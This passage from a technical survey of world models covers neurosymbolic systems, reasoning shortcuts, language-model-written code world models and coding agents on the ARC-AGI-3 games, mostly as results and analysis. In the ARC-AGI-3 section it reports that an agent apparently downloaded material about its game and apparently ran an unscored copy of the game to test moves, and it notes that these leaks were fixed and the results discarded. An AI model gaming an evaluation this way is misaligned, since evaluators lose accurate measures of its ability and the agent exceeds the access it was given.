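They compared CGWM with two other systems. The first, LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), is a purely neural model introduced for robot-control tasks. It turns an image into a vector and predicts the next vector. Training on prediction alone would reward it for giving every image the same vector, a degenerate solution much like the Apperception Engine's theory in which everything is `p`. A second loss term prevents this by forcing the vectors to spread out. The second system, NeSy-MM, is a neurosymbolic model by De Smet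 and colleagues. It received the same rules and labels as CGWM but treats each formula as either true or false in states sampled from its encoder's output.

The table gives F1 scores for the agent and the door, the two things that change in Two Rooms. F1 combines the share of reported objects that are present with the share of present objects that the system reports. A perfect score is 1. LeWorldModel has no named concepts, so the researchers trained a probe on the true states to predict the concepts from its vectors.

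| System | Recordings | From the image | After 10 imagined steps | After 40 imagined steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGWM | 3,200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CGWM | 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| LeWorldModel | 3,200 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| LeWorldModel | 50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| NeSy-MM | 3,200 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

CGWM's success depends on the details of its training. Without the blocked gradient, its average F1 over all concepts in Two Rooms fell from 1.00 to 0.25 with 3,200 recordings, and in Ice Slider none of the ten runs learned to find the agent. Without the entropy term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{H}}$, the Two Rooms score was 0.63. It was 0.18 with Gödel logic, a version of fuzzy logic in which "and" takes the smaller of two degrees and "or" the larger. Under Gödel logic, only one number in each formula receives a gradient, which makes learning slow or impossible. However, Gödel logic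 with added noise worked better for planning, where the system must pick one of four actions, and CGWM can switch between the two logics without retraining.

In the planning tests, each system had to solve 100 new maps per random start:

| Percentage of maps solved | CGWM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with a door but no lava | 100.0 | 37.8 |
| Two Rooms with a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9 | 7.2 |
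| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100.0 | 69.1 |
| Ice Slider, only as many moves as the shortest solution | 100.0 | 3.6 |

CGWM also solved 96.3% of the standard Two Rooms maps with lava. On maps with 18 lava squares instead of 6, it solved 88.4% without retraining, while LeWorldModel rarely reached the goal. The researchers gave CGWM new transition rules for the door that keeps opening and closing and crushes an agent standing in it, but left the encoder unchanged.

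### What the rules already contain

LeWorldModel had some advantages in these tests, since it received a reward at every step, trained for four times as many steps and saw a new image after every five actions. But CGWM had a much bigger advantage because it started with the exact rules of the game. If its encoder reads the first image correctly, exact rules predict every later state of a deterministic game correctly, for any number of steps. The moving-door test was especially uneven, since CGWM received the new rules and LeWorldModel received no information about the change. The tests also used a small convolutional version of LeWorldModel adapted to the grid instead of the 15-million-parameter transformer that Maes and colleagues published.

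The comparison with NeSy-MM is more informative because both systems had the same knowledge. It shows that CGWM's training method is much better at connecting the symbols to the images. Learning six concepts from 50 recordings with three labels each is impressive. The planning scores are less impressive because every test map had a solution, and an ordinary search program with a correct state and exact rules could find it each time. Andreoni and colleagues used gradient ascent instead because they hope to extend the system to continuous quantities, which such a search handles poorly.

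CGWM has three acknowledged limits: it assumes that the rules are complete, that a single image shows the whole state, and that nothing happens by chance. The encoder also has to know the size of the grid. These conditions rarely hold outside games whose designers can write down the rules. An auditor also learns less from CGWM's written rules than from the Apperception Engine's, because a person wrote CGWM's entire transition function before training began. Reading it shows what that person believed about the game. Everything the machine learned is in the encoder's weights, which are no easier to read than those of the Sokoban engine's network.

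### Reasoning shortcuts

A system of this kind can satisfy every rule and get every label right while its symbols stand for the wrong things. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut. In their main example, a network detects pedestrians and red lights, and a written rule makes the car stop if either is present. The training data show only whether the car should stop. If the network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should.

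The mistake appears when someone reuses the network with different rules. With this network, an ambulance allowed to pass red lights in an emergency would drive at pedestrians. The network's explanations are also wrong. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the stated reason is a red light that isn't there. An engineer could validly prove that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but the proof would not protect anyone on the road.

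Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts in a task by counting the ways of misreporting the situation that leave every label correct. If $M_y$ is the number of situations that lead to the label $y$, and the network is flexible enough to learn any mapping, the number of shortcuts is

$$\prod_y M_y^{M_y} - 1$$

where the 1 stands for the correct mapping. The driving example has four situations. Only the empty road leads to "go", so the network must report it correctly. A pedestrian, a red light, or both lead to "stop", and the network can report each of these three as any of the three. That gives $1^1 \times 3^3 - 1 = 26$ shortcuts. More data would not remove any of them, since the count already assumes that the training data include all four situations.

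The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the training data, the loss and what the network is able to learn. For example, the task of deciding whether two binary digits differ has 15 shortcuts if one network reads both digits together, but only one if the same network reads each digit separately, which is to swap 0 and 1 throughout. When there are no shortcuts and the data are free of noise, a network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts, provided that the logic cannot assign full confidence to a label when the network divides its confidence between readings that lead to different labels. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. A task can be free of shortcuts only if swapping two concepts always breaks some rule, and even then some shortcuts may remain. *Neuro-Symbolic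 Continual Learning* (2023) points out that fuzzy logic does not prevent shortcuts by itself, because softening a rule usually preserves its unintended solutions.

Rules about time have the same problem. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which an agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. Nothing in the task distinguishes the pickaxe from the gem, so the network may swap them. The temporal formulas commonly used in such games allow a very large number of shortcuts.

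CGWM's near-perfect F1 scores show that it avoided shortcuts in its two games, where its rules and labels allow few of them. In Two Rooms, for example, the goal and the lava both stay still and end the episode, but they have separate labels, and there is exactly one goal. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that weaker knowledge could allow shortcuts. They could measure F1 only because the game supplied the true state of every square, which a camera in a kitchen would not provide.

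There are more shortcuts when the system also has to learn the rules, because a wrong concept and a wrong rule can cancel each other out. Even labelling the concepts directly may not produce the right rules in that case. Systems that learn concepts and rules at once, as the Sokoban engine did, are therefore more prone to these shortcuts than CGWM.

### Ways to prevent shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves, for example by marking which images contain pedestrians. This takes a lot of work, and in the worst case people have to label every combination of concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) needs far fewer labels. It gives each concept a few labelled examples, called prototypes, and classifies new images by how similar they are to these prototypes. This works if images of the same concept form a distinct cluster.

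Other remedies change the task. Requiring the network's concepts to contain enough information to redraw the image stops it from merging two concepts, but not from swapping them. Adding a rule or training on a second task that uses the same concepts can break a symmetry, but whether a second task is enough is easy to misjudge. Marconato and colleagues consider a network that learns to read digits from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. They write that adding the products, 4 × 5 = 20 and 3 × 2 = 6, leaves only the correct reading. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets both sums and both products right, because neither operation depends on order. Adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 does leave only the correct reading, because the first determines how the network reads 5, and the other digits follow from that.

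Since people make such mistakes, it helps to check a task with software before training. One program estimates how many shortcuts a task has, and another, written in answer set programming, determines whether it has any. For shortcuts that remain, a method called bears trains five to ten networks and pushes them towards different solutions. If the networks agree on green lights but disagree on pedestrians, an overseer knows not to trust the pedestrian symbol.

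According to the survey's overview, two of the remedies, concept labels and prototypes, removed all shortcuts from benchmarks with digits and simple shapes. Researchers have tested four remedies on real driving images, including these two, and none removed all the shortcuts.

### Predicates from a vision-language model

People have to choose CGWM's concepts and write its rules. Pix2pred, the system in *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), gets both from demonstrations using a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text. It starts with a few recordings of a person doing a task, such as wiping a table. The vision-language model proposes predicates that might matter, often more than 100, and judges whether each is true in each image. Pix2pred then searches for a small set of these that makes planning efficient, and learns rules that give the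 conditions and effects of each of the robot's skills.

The resulting predicates have English names, such as `OnFloor` and `IsEraser`, whereas the Apperception Engine would have produced `p1` and `p2`. On a real robot, pix2pred produced a correct plan in all 15 trials of a cleaning task after 6 demonstrations, and in 10 of 15 trials of a juice-making task after 10 demonstrations. A vision-language model that planned directly from the same demonstrations produced correct plans in 11 cleaning trials and 5 juice-making trials. The gap was widest on new goals that required combining steps from different demonstrations.

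People still have to supply the robot's skills and a description of every relevant object, and the objects must stay in view. All the failures on the real robot came from the vision-language model misjudging a predicate, not from errors in the rules. The robot used Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and newer ones may make fewer such errors. A model trained on a huge number of captioned images is less likely to confuse an eraser with a cup than a network trained only on stop-or-go labels. But the predicate's English name makes it look more reliable than it is, because its meaning in practice is determined by the outputs of an opaque network.

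Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, start from neural world models and try to give their vectors a physical meaning. They recommend assigning parts of the vector to particular physical roles, building in how quantities should or should not change when the scene changes, combining strong and weak forms of supervision, and dividing the output into parts that are easier to check. Peper and colleagues call a model physically interpretable if there is a translation $v$ from its vectors $z$ to physical quantities, such as positions and speeds, for which

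$$v(\text{dyn}(z)) = \text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}(v(z))$$

Predicting with the model and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then applying the true physics. This standard is demanding for predictions, since it must hold for every vector, but weaker on meaning, since it requires only that some translation exists. A model that swapped two quantities would pass because a translation could swap them back, but an auditor who did not know that translation would misread the model.

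## World models that language models write as code

Pix2pred asked a vision-language model for individual predicates. Since 2024, researchers have also asked language models to write the whole transition function, usually in Python. The result is a code world model. (The name has a second use. Li and colleagues list a system called Code World Model that is itself a neural language model and predicts what a program will output.)

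### The propose-test-repair loop

A language model proposes a program, recorded transitions test it, and the system sends any failures back to the language model for repair. Take a lamp with a single push button. A first draft might be:

```
def step(lamp, action):
    if action == "press":
        return "on"
    return lamp
```

The test runs the draft on every recorded state and action and compares the output with the recorded next state. Suppose there are three recorded transitions. The draft gets two right, but when someone presses the button with the lamp on, it predicts "on" and the recording has "off". This counterexample goes into a new prompt together with the draft, and the language model returns a repaired version:

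```
def step(lamp, action):
    if action == "press":
        return "off" if lamp == "on" else "on"
    return lamp
```

The repair passes all three tests, but so does this rival:

```
def step(lamp, action):
    if action == "press" and lamp == "on":
        return "off"
    return "on"
```

| Lamp | Action | Recorded result | Draft | Repair | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | press | on | on | on | on |
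| on | none | on | on | on | on |
| on | press | off | **on** | off | off |
| off | none | not recorded | off | off | **on** |

The rival program turns the lamp on when nobody touches it. It is also slightly shorter than the repair, so choosing the shorter program would be a mistake here. A language model will almost certainly write the sensible version because its training text contains a lot about lamps. The method depends on this prior knowledge wherever the recordings have gaps. If the lamp had a sensor that switched it on at dusk, the same knowledge would make the model more likely to write the wrong program.

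### What the change of method costs and gains

The Apperception Engine's solver returns one of the shortest acceptable theories in a template, whereas a language model samples a few programs that may not include the shortest one or even a correct one. The loop also doesn't enforce the unity conditions. A Python program can store "on" and "off" as separate variables and set both to true. It can also contain one `if` for each recorded transition, like the useless theory that only records its data. Such a program passes every test, and the only safeguard against it is the language model's tendency to write general code.

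Python is also not purely declarative, so its lines are harder to interpret on their own. But Python programs can be much richer, because the language has arithmetic, loops and counters, which the engine would have to build from invented predicates. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) name the work applying the engine to Sokoban as one of their inspirations, but argue that such methods will not be generally applicable until they support general-purpose languages like Python.

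The search also needs far fewer resources. The engine's Sokoban search took 48 hours, while WorldCoder needed about $15 worth of language-model use to write its Sokoban program. The engine had a harder task, though, because it started from pixels with no prior knowledge of the game. Once the program is written, the language model is no longer needed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that planning with the finished world model only requires running Python.

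### WorldCoder: one program for everything

WorldCoder represents a state as a list of objects with names, grid positions and a few other properties, such as whether a door is locked. GPT-4 writes one Python function for the transitions and another for the reward. The program has to satisfy two conditions. It must reproduce every recorded transition and reward:

$$\hat T(s,a) = s' \quad\text{and}\quad \hat R(s,a,s') = r \qquad \text{for every recorded } (s,a,r,s')$$

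The program must also be optimistic, meaning it must predict that some sequence of actions reaches the goal and earns a reward. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key, and the agent has never found the key. An optimistic program might give a reward for touching the key. The agent then goes to the key, finds out whether the guess was right, and corrects the program. This makes exploration more purposeful, but it also makes the program harder to interpret, because the code does not show which lines the data support and which are there to make the goal reachable.

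Repairs often fail, so the system has to decide which draft to repair next. Tang and colleagues estimate each draft's chance of a successful repair with a Beta distribution, whose starting parameters depend on $h$, the fraction of the recorded data that the draft reproduces:

$$\text{Beta}\big(1+5h,\; 1+5(1-h)\big)$$

A draft that gets 60% right starts at Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 0.57, and one that gets 50% right starts at Beta(3.5, 3.5), with a mean of 0.5. Each failed repair adds 1 to the second parameter, so the first draft's mean falls to 0.5 after one failure and 0.44 after two, below the second draft's. The system draws a random number from each distribution and repairs the draft with the highest draw, so it usually works on promising drafts without getting stuck on one. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) addressed the same problem with a tree search.

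In Sokoban, WorldCoder built its world model from the agent's first 50 actions, and the model also worked on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 almost certainly had prior knowledge of Sokoban, a game from 1982, but that knowledge alone was not enough, since an agent that used the language model to choose each move solved only about 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder failed on levels with five or more boxes, which Tang and colleagues attribute to their simple planner rather than the world model.

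They also tested it on Minigrid, a set of small grid games with keys, doors and boxes. The agent could reuse its program from one game to the next, adding rules only for new objects. When it learned each game from scratch, it solved the harder ones only with the optimism condition. Both sets of games are fully visible and deterministic.

### PoE-World: multiplying small programs

One large program is hard to repair because every change can break something else. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write hundreds of small programs instead. Each covers one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The model multiplies their predictions:

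$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t})^{\theta_i}$$

Here $o_{1:t}$ and $a_{1:t}$ are all the observations and actions so far, $p_i$ is the prediction of program $i$, and $\theta_i$ is its weight. The programs are deterministic. The system turns each output into a probability distribution that peaks at the value the program sets and gives a little probability to every other value. If a program doesn't set a property, its prediction for that property is uniform.

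Suppose program A sets the player's horizontal velocity to −2 when the action is "left", and program B sets it to 0 when there is a wall on the player's left. The only possible velocities are −2, 0 and 2, a program's chosen value gets a probability of 0.8, and the weights are 1 for A and 2 for B. If the player presses "left" beside a wall, the calculation is:

| Velocity | A | B | A × B² | Final probability |
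|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of all three, 0.073. Away from walls, B gives each velocity one third, which scales all three products equally, so the result is A's 80%, 10% and 10%. If both weights were 1, the velocities −2 and 0 would each get 47% beside the wall.

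The system chooses the weights that make the recorded frames most probable, then deletes programs whose weights are close to zero, so bad programs don't need to be repaired. But a reader can no longer tell what a line such as "left means −2" does from that line alone, because its effect depends on the program's weight and on every other program that sets the same velocity.

The product treats properties such as two objects' velocities as independent once the history is known. Piriyakulkij and colleagues therefore add hard constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. They also let programs use the whole history instead of adding hidden states, so a program can count how long the player has been falling. Adding a shared hidden variable would mean revising every program, because each would take it as an input.

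The tests used two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game that is notoriously hard for reinforcement learning. PoE-World started with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames per game and played for at most 3,000 steps. The "altered" versions contain the same kinds of objects in different numbers or arrangements, and had no demonstrations.

| Average score | Pong | Pong, altered | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, altered |
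|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random moves | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |

A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21, so PoE-World lost clearly, though by less than the other methods given little data. PPO, the neural baseline, overtook it after more than a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, any positive score means the agent collected a key, which only PoE-World did.

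On random frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the model predicted the whole next observation correctly only 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder, and 5 of 9 planning attempts succeeded. Removing the hard constraints barely changed accuracy, at 30%, but only 2 of 9 attempts succeeded. One-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is good enough for planning.

PoE-World's program for Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines and includes the rules for platforms and ladders. WorldCoder's program has fewer than 100 lines. It lets the player fly around the map and includes a bullet-firing ability that the game does not have.

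### OneLife: laws for a random world

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) models a world where much more depends on chance. In Crafter, an open-world survival game, a player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, and fights zombies that move partly at random. The researchers rebuilt the game as Crafter-OO, which provides the complete state as structured text. Their system, OneLife, learns from a single episode without rewards or goals.

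A law in OneLife consists of a precondition and an effect. Khan and colleagues print this one as Python, here in shortened form:

```
precondition:   the action is "make stone pickaxe"
                and the player has at least 1 wood and 1 stone
effect:         wood - 1,   stone - 1,   stone pickaxes + 1
```

For each property $o$ of the next state, such as a zombie's position, the model combines only the laws whose preconditions hold and whose effects concern that property:

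$$p(o = v \mid s, a) \;\propto \prod_{i \,\in\, \mathcal{I}_o(s,a)} \phi_i(o = v \mid s, a)^{\theta_i}$$

$\mathcal{I}_o(s,a)$ is the set of those laws, and $\phi_i$ is the probability that law $i$ assigns to the value $v$. Laws can conflict. For example, one learned law leaves skeletons where they are and another moves them at random, and the weights determine how the two predictions are mixed.

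A player making random moves survives for about 100 steps, so a language model explored the game instead and lasted about 400 on average. A language model then wrote laws that might explain each change in the recording, and the system fitted the weights.

Khan and colleagues tested whether the model ranked the true next state first among 7 to 11 candidates. The others were altered states that broke the rules.

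| Method | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 |
| OneLife without fitted weights | 13.0% | 0.429 |
| OneLife's laws with PoE-World's fitting method | 10.8% | 0.351 |
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 |

Mean reciprocal rank is 1 if the true state always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. OneLife did best, and beat the PoE-World variant on 16 of 23 game mechanics, but it still ranked an impossible state first more than 80% of the time. The next states it generated differed from the true ones in about nine places, roughly 6% of the state. Khan and colleagues do not compare this with a model that predicts no change, which could score well because most of the state stays the same between steps.

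They say that PoE-World does worse because programs with nothing to contribute add uniform predictions, which make the combined prediction less certain. But a uniform prediction cancels out in PoE-World's formula, as program B's did away from the wall, so the gap in the scores needs another explanation.

OneLife also chose between two plans in each of three tasks, such as attacking zombies immediately or making a sword first. It chose correctly all three times, with plans of up to about 30 steps, but random guessing would do the same one time in eight. The study did not compare OneLife with a neural world model.

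OneLife had sources of information besides the episode. The description of the state includes names such as `wood_pickaxe` and `make_iron_sword`, which reveal much of what the game is about. The prompt also allows the language model to propose laws for recipes that it has not seen. If the precondition of such a law never held during the episode, the episode provides no evidence for setting the law's weight.

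The pickaxe law omits one of Crafter's requirements, that the player stand near a crafting table. The recording was short, and perhaps the player was always near a table when the recipe worked. Because the law is readable, anyone who knows the game can see the omission immediately.

### Turning rulebooks into simulators

Some environments come with written rules. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and recordings of five games played at random. The model wrote a Python simulator with functions for the legal moves, the next state, what each player can see, and the rewards. Every recorded transition became several automatic tests, and the repair loop ran until the simulator passed them all or reached its limit on language-model calls. A standard planner, Monte Carlo tree search, then chose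 each move by simulating 1,000 continuations.

The researchers invented four of the ten games so that the language model could not have seen their code. The loop produced accurate simulators for the five games where players see everything. The planner played about as well with these simulators as with the real game code, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when that model chose its own moves.

In games with hidden cards, the agent has to guess what it cannot see before it can plan, so the language model also writes a function that proposes a complete history of the game, including those cards. The simulator replays that history, and the test checks that the replay reproduces everything the player saw. The test catches impossible guesses but not wrong probabilities. In poker, a function that always gave the opponent the same low card would pass whenever that card was possible, and the planner would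 bet too confidently.

| Game | Transitions correct, recorded games | Transitions correct, new games | Hidden histories consistent, new games | Language-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war (invented) | 100% | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

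Three simulators passed every test and still made mistakes in new games. Gin rummy defeated the method, probably, as Lehrach and colleagues suggest, because its scoring has so many stages. (Their text gives slightly higher transition figures for it, 84% and 79%.)

These recordings included the hidden cards. Lehrach and colleagues also tried a harder setting in which the learner saw only what one player would see. The tests in this setting check only that the hidden history and the simulator together reproduce the player's observations, so degenerate solutions like those of the Apperception Engine can pass. The written rules and the required set of functions are meant to exclude such solutions. In Bargaining, the programs passed every test on the recorded games but only 67% of those on new games. In Gin rummy, they passed about 10% of the tests on new games.

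When given recordings that included the hidden cards, the system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games and lost at Hand of war. Gin rummy is one of the nine because Gemini played it very badly and often forfeited by failing to give a valid move. So winning is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate, and *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found that accuracy on random games does not guarantee good play. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and its successors may be better at playing the games and at writing simulators. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) aims to have much smaller language models write the same kind of simulator, including the function that guesses hidden histories.

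### Testing without recordings

When there are no recordings to test a world model against, language models can write the tests. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a text description and divides the work among several language-model agents. One searches the web for missing details, another writes the world model, and two more test it. One tester writes checks for individual functions, and the other tries to carry out tasks inside the model and reports problems such as unreachable goals. The testers write new tests for each draft instead of using a fixed set.

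The main test used 103 planning problems in PDDL, a standard language that describes actions by their preconditions and effects. With GPT-4.1-mini, 93% of Agent2World's models were valid PDDL, compared with 78% for an earlier repair method and 46% for a single attempt without feedback. The contents of Agent2World's models were less reliable, with F1 scores against reference versions of 87% for predicates, 64% for preconditions and 68% for effects.

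A weakness of this approach is that the same language model plays every role. If it misreads the description, the agent that writes the world model and the agents that test it may all make the same mistake. Recorded transitions avoid this problem because they come from the environment.

Hu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 1,526 successful repair sessions. The share of the PDDL models it wrote that were valid rose from 28% to 45%.

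### How little data code models need

| System | Environment | Data for the code model | Neural comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | Sokoban | 50 actions | Deep reinforcement learning needed over 1 million steps |
| PoE-World | Pong | Under 1,000 frames, then up to 3,000 steps | PPO did better after more than 1 million steps |
| PoE-World | Montezuma's Revenge | Under 1,000 frames, then up to 3,000 steps | PPO scored nothing in 20 million steps |
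| OneLife | Crafter-OO | One episode, about 400 steps | None |
| Lehrach and colleagues | Ten board, card and bargaining games | Written rules and five games | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same information, chose moves directly |

The differences are too large to be measurement error, but they do not all come from using code. The language models brought prior knowledge, some of it about these games, while the reinforcement learners started with none. PPO also had no demonstration, and it learns which action to take rather than a world model.

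People supplied some of the information these systems used. Khan and colleagues report that PoE-World uses more than 30 prompts, written for mechanics that its developers had identified beforehand. Lehrach and colleagues gave the language model the full rules, so the recordings mainly helped to find programming errors. The results on games they invented are good evidence that the method does not depend on memorized code, but the model was translating rules into Python and did not have to discover them.

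Neural world models can also start from pretrained language models. Li and colleagues describe a study that collected 40,000 to 70,000 recordings for each of five text environments to train such models. That is thousands of times more than the code systems used, though the environments were different. None of the experiments in the table gave a pretrained neural model and a code-writing model the same symbolic data from an unfamiliar world, which a fair comparison would require.

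The control experiments are stronger evidence for code. The agent that asked GPT-4 for each Sokoban move had the same prior knowledge as WorldCoder, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose moves using the same rules and recordings that it used to write its simulators. In both cases, writing that knowledge as a program and planning with it usually worked better than choosing moves directly.

### Where code models fail

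All these systems need someone to decide in advance what the world contains. WorldCoder and OneLife receive a list of objects with named properties. PoE-World relies on a program that extracts objects from Atari screens. This program was so unreliable that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to fix it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. A language model could in principle write code that assumes an object the extractor missed, just as the Apperception Engine assumed a hidden cell, but WorldCoder, PoE-World and OneLife don't search for such objects.

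Continuous physics is another difficulty. WorldCoder's states are discrete, and so are all the distributions that OneLife has used so far. PoE-World tracks movement by the pixel, but does not model the physics of landing in Montezuma's Revenge. It predicts a generic downward path and uses the hard constraints to correct the result. *Code World Model* (2026) splits the work between a coding agent, which maintains the state of the world in a program, and a neural video model, which turns that state into realistic images. A person can read the rules that govern the state, but not how the video model draws it.

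Large hidden states, such as those in Gin rummy, are even harder to model. The number of possible histories grows with every unseen card, and a test can only check that a guess is consistent with what the player saw. Web pages are harder to model than Gin rummy because much of what determines the next page is on a server that the agent cannot inspect, and no rulebook describes it. Li and colleagues report that one project collected more than a million recordings of web use to train a neural model.

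Most of the successes above began with named objects, written rules or a demonstration. The ARC-AGI-3 games provide none of these, so an agent has to work out what the objects are before it can write a rule about them.

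## Explicit world models on the ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 to test how efficiently an AI system can learn something new. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, chooses an action and sees the next grid. The player has to work out what the actions do, which cells form an object, and how to win. Each game has several levels that share their rules and usually get harder. The foundation has published 25 games with 183 levels and keeps others private.

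The games are deterministic, but identical screens can still lead to different next screens. A model of a game where this happens needs hidden state. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) gives the example of a level larger than the screen, where the same picture can appear at two camera positions.

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). It compares the number of actions $a_\ell$ that a player used on level $\ell$ with a baseline $h_\ell$ from people playing the game for the first time:

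$$e_\ell = \min\{115,\; 100\,(h_\ell/a_\ell)^2\} \text{ if the level is completed, otherwise } 0$$

$$\text{RHAE} = \min\left\{\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell \ell},\;\; 100\,\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, c_\ell}{\sum_\ell \ell}\right\}$$

Here $c_\ell$ is 1 for a completed level and 0 otherwise, and later levels count for more. Suppose a game has three levels with baselines of 20, 30 and 50 actions. An agent completes level 1 in 40 actions, which earns 25 points. It completes level 2 in 20 actions, which earns 115 points because the cap reduces the score from 225. It never finishes level 3. Its score for the game is $(1 \times 25 + 2 \times 115 + 3 \times 0)/6 = 42.5$.

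Only actions in the game count toward the score. Thinking, writing code and simulating cost money but don't lower the score, so an accurate world model should be valuable. But every experiment an agent needs to build one uses actions.

### A coding agent with a Python model

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested Codex, an OpenAI agent that can write and run code, on the games. The agent's workspace contained empty templates for a transition function, a planner, and code that converts between screens and states. The agent filled these in by repeatedly proposing, testing, and repairing code, and a controller repeatedly prompted it to simplify the result. Another program carried out plans in the model and the game side by side and stopped as soon as a cell differed between them.

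With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% on average. With the older GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and scored 41.29%. Service outages or usage limits cut short seven of the ten games that GPT-5.5 did not finish, so its score might have been somewhat higher without these interruptions. Results on individual games varied widely. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on one game where GPT-5.5 scored 58%, and 4% on another where GPT-5.5 scored 75%. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong model early and keeps refining it.

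Earlier versions of the test setup leaked information. In one run the agent apparently downloaded material about the game it was playing, and in another it apparently started a second copy of the game to try moves without being scored. Rodionov fixed these leaks, removed the benchmark's name from everything the agent could see, and discarded the affected results.

The study had no comparison agent without a world model, so it could not show whether the model was responsible for the score.

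### Adding one requirement at a time

Rodionov's follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a simpler agent. The textual version had to describe its understanding of the game in words. The executable version also had to maintain a runnable model and planner. The simplification version added regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules. The verification version added fixed templates, test programs and a requirement to reproduce every recorded screen exactly.

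The table gives the average score on the 25 public games, with the computation used in brackets. Computation is measured in millions of "cost tokens", which weight each token by its price. "High" and "xhigh" are settings for how much the language model reasons.

| Language model | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (81) | 33.54 (66) | 30.60 (127) | 39.16 (148) |
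| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (98) | 44.72 (104) | 53.10 (177) | 53.72 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (63) | 51.16 (54) | 58.35 (138) | 65.64 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (68) | 69.70 (74) | 73.09 (163) | 74.78 (222) |

Requiring an executable model without the other additions lowered the score in three of the four settings. Simplification helped in three settings, and the full verification package scored highest in all four, using about two to three times as much computation as the textual version. The language model and its reasoning time affected the score more than the choice of version did. Averaged over the four versions, the score rises from 34 in the top row to 73 in the bottom row, while the best and worst versions within a row differ by 5 to 14 points.

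Small differences in score mean little because each version played each game only once per setting. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh, the verification version scored below 5 on a game where it had scored between 48 and 100 in the other settings. A score of 100 on that game would have raised its average by almost 4 points, which is more than its lead over the textual version.

The verification version received templates and test programs along with the replay requirement, so any of these could explain its lead. The textual version could still write and run Python at any time, so the experiment tests whether an agent should be required to maintain a program as its world model, not whether it benefits from code.

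Rodionov then repeated the two extreme versions with a stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Version and effort | Score | Levels unsolved | Actions | Cost tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual, xhigh | 92.34 | 5 | – | 32 |
| Verification, xhigh | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Textual, max | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Verification, max | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

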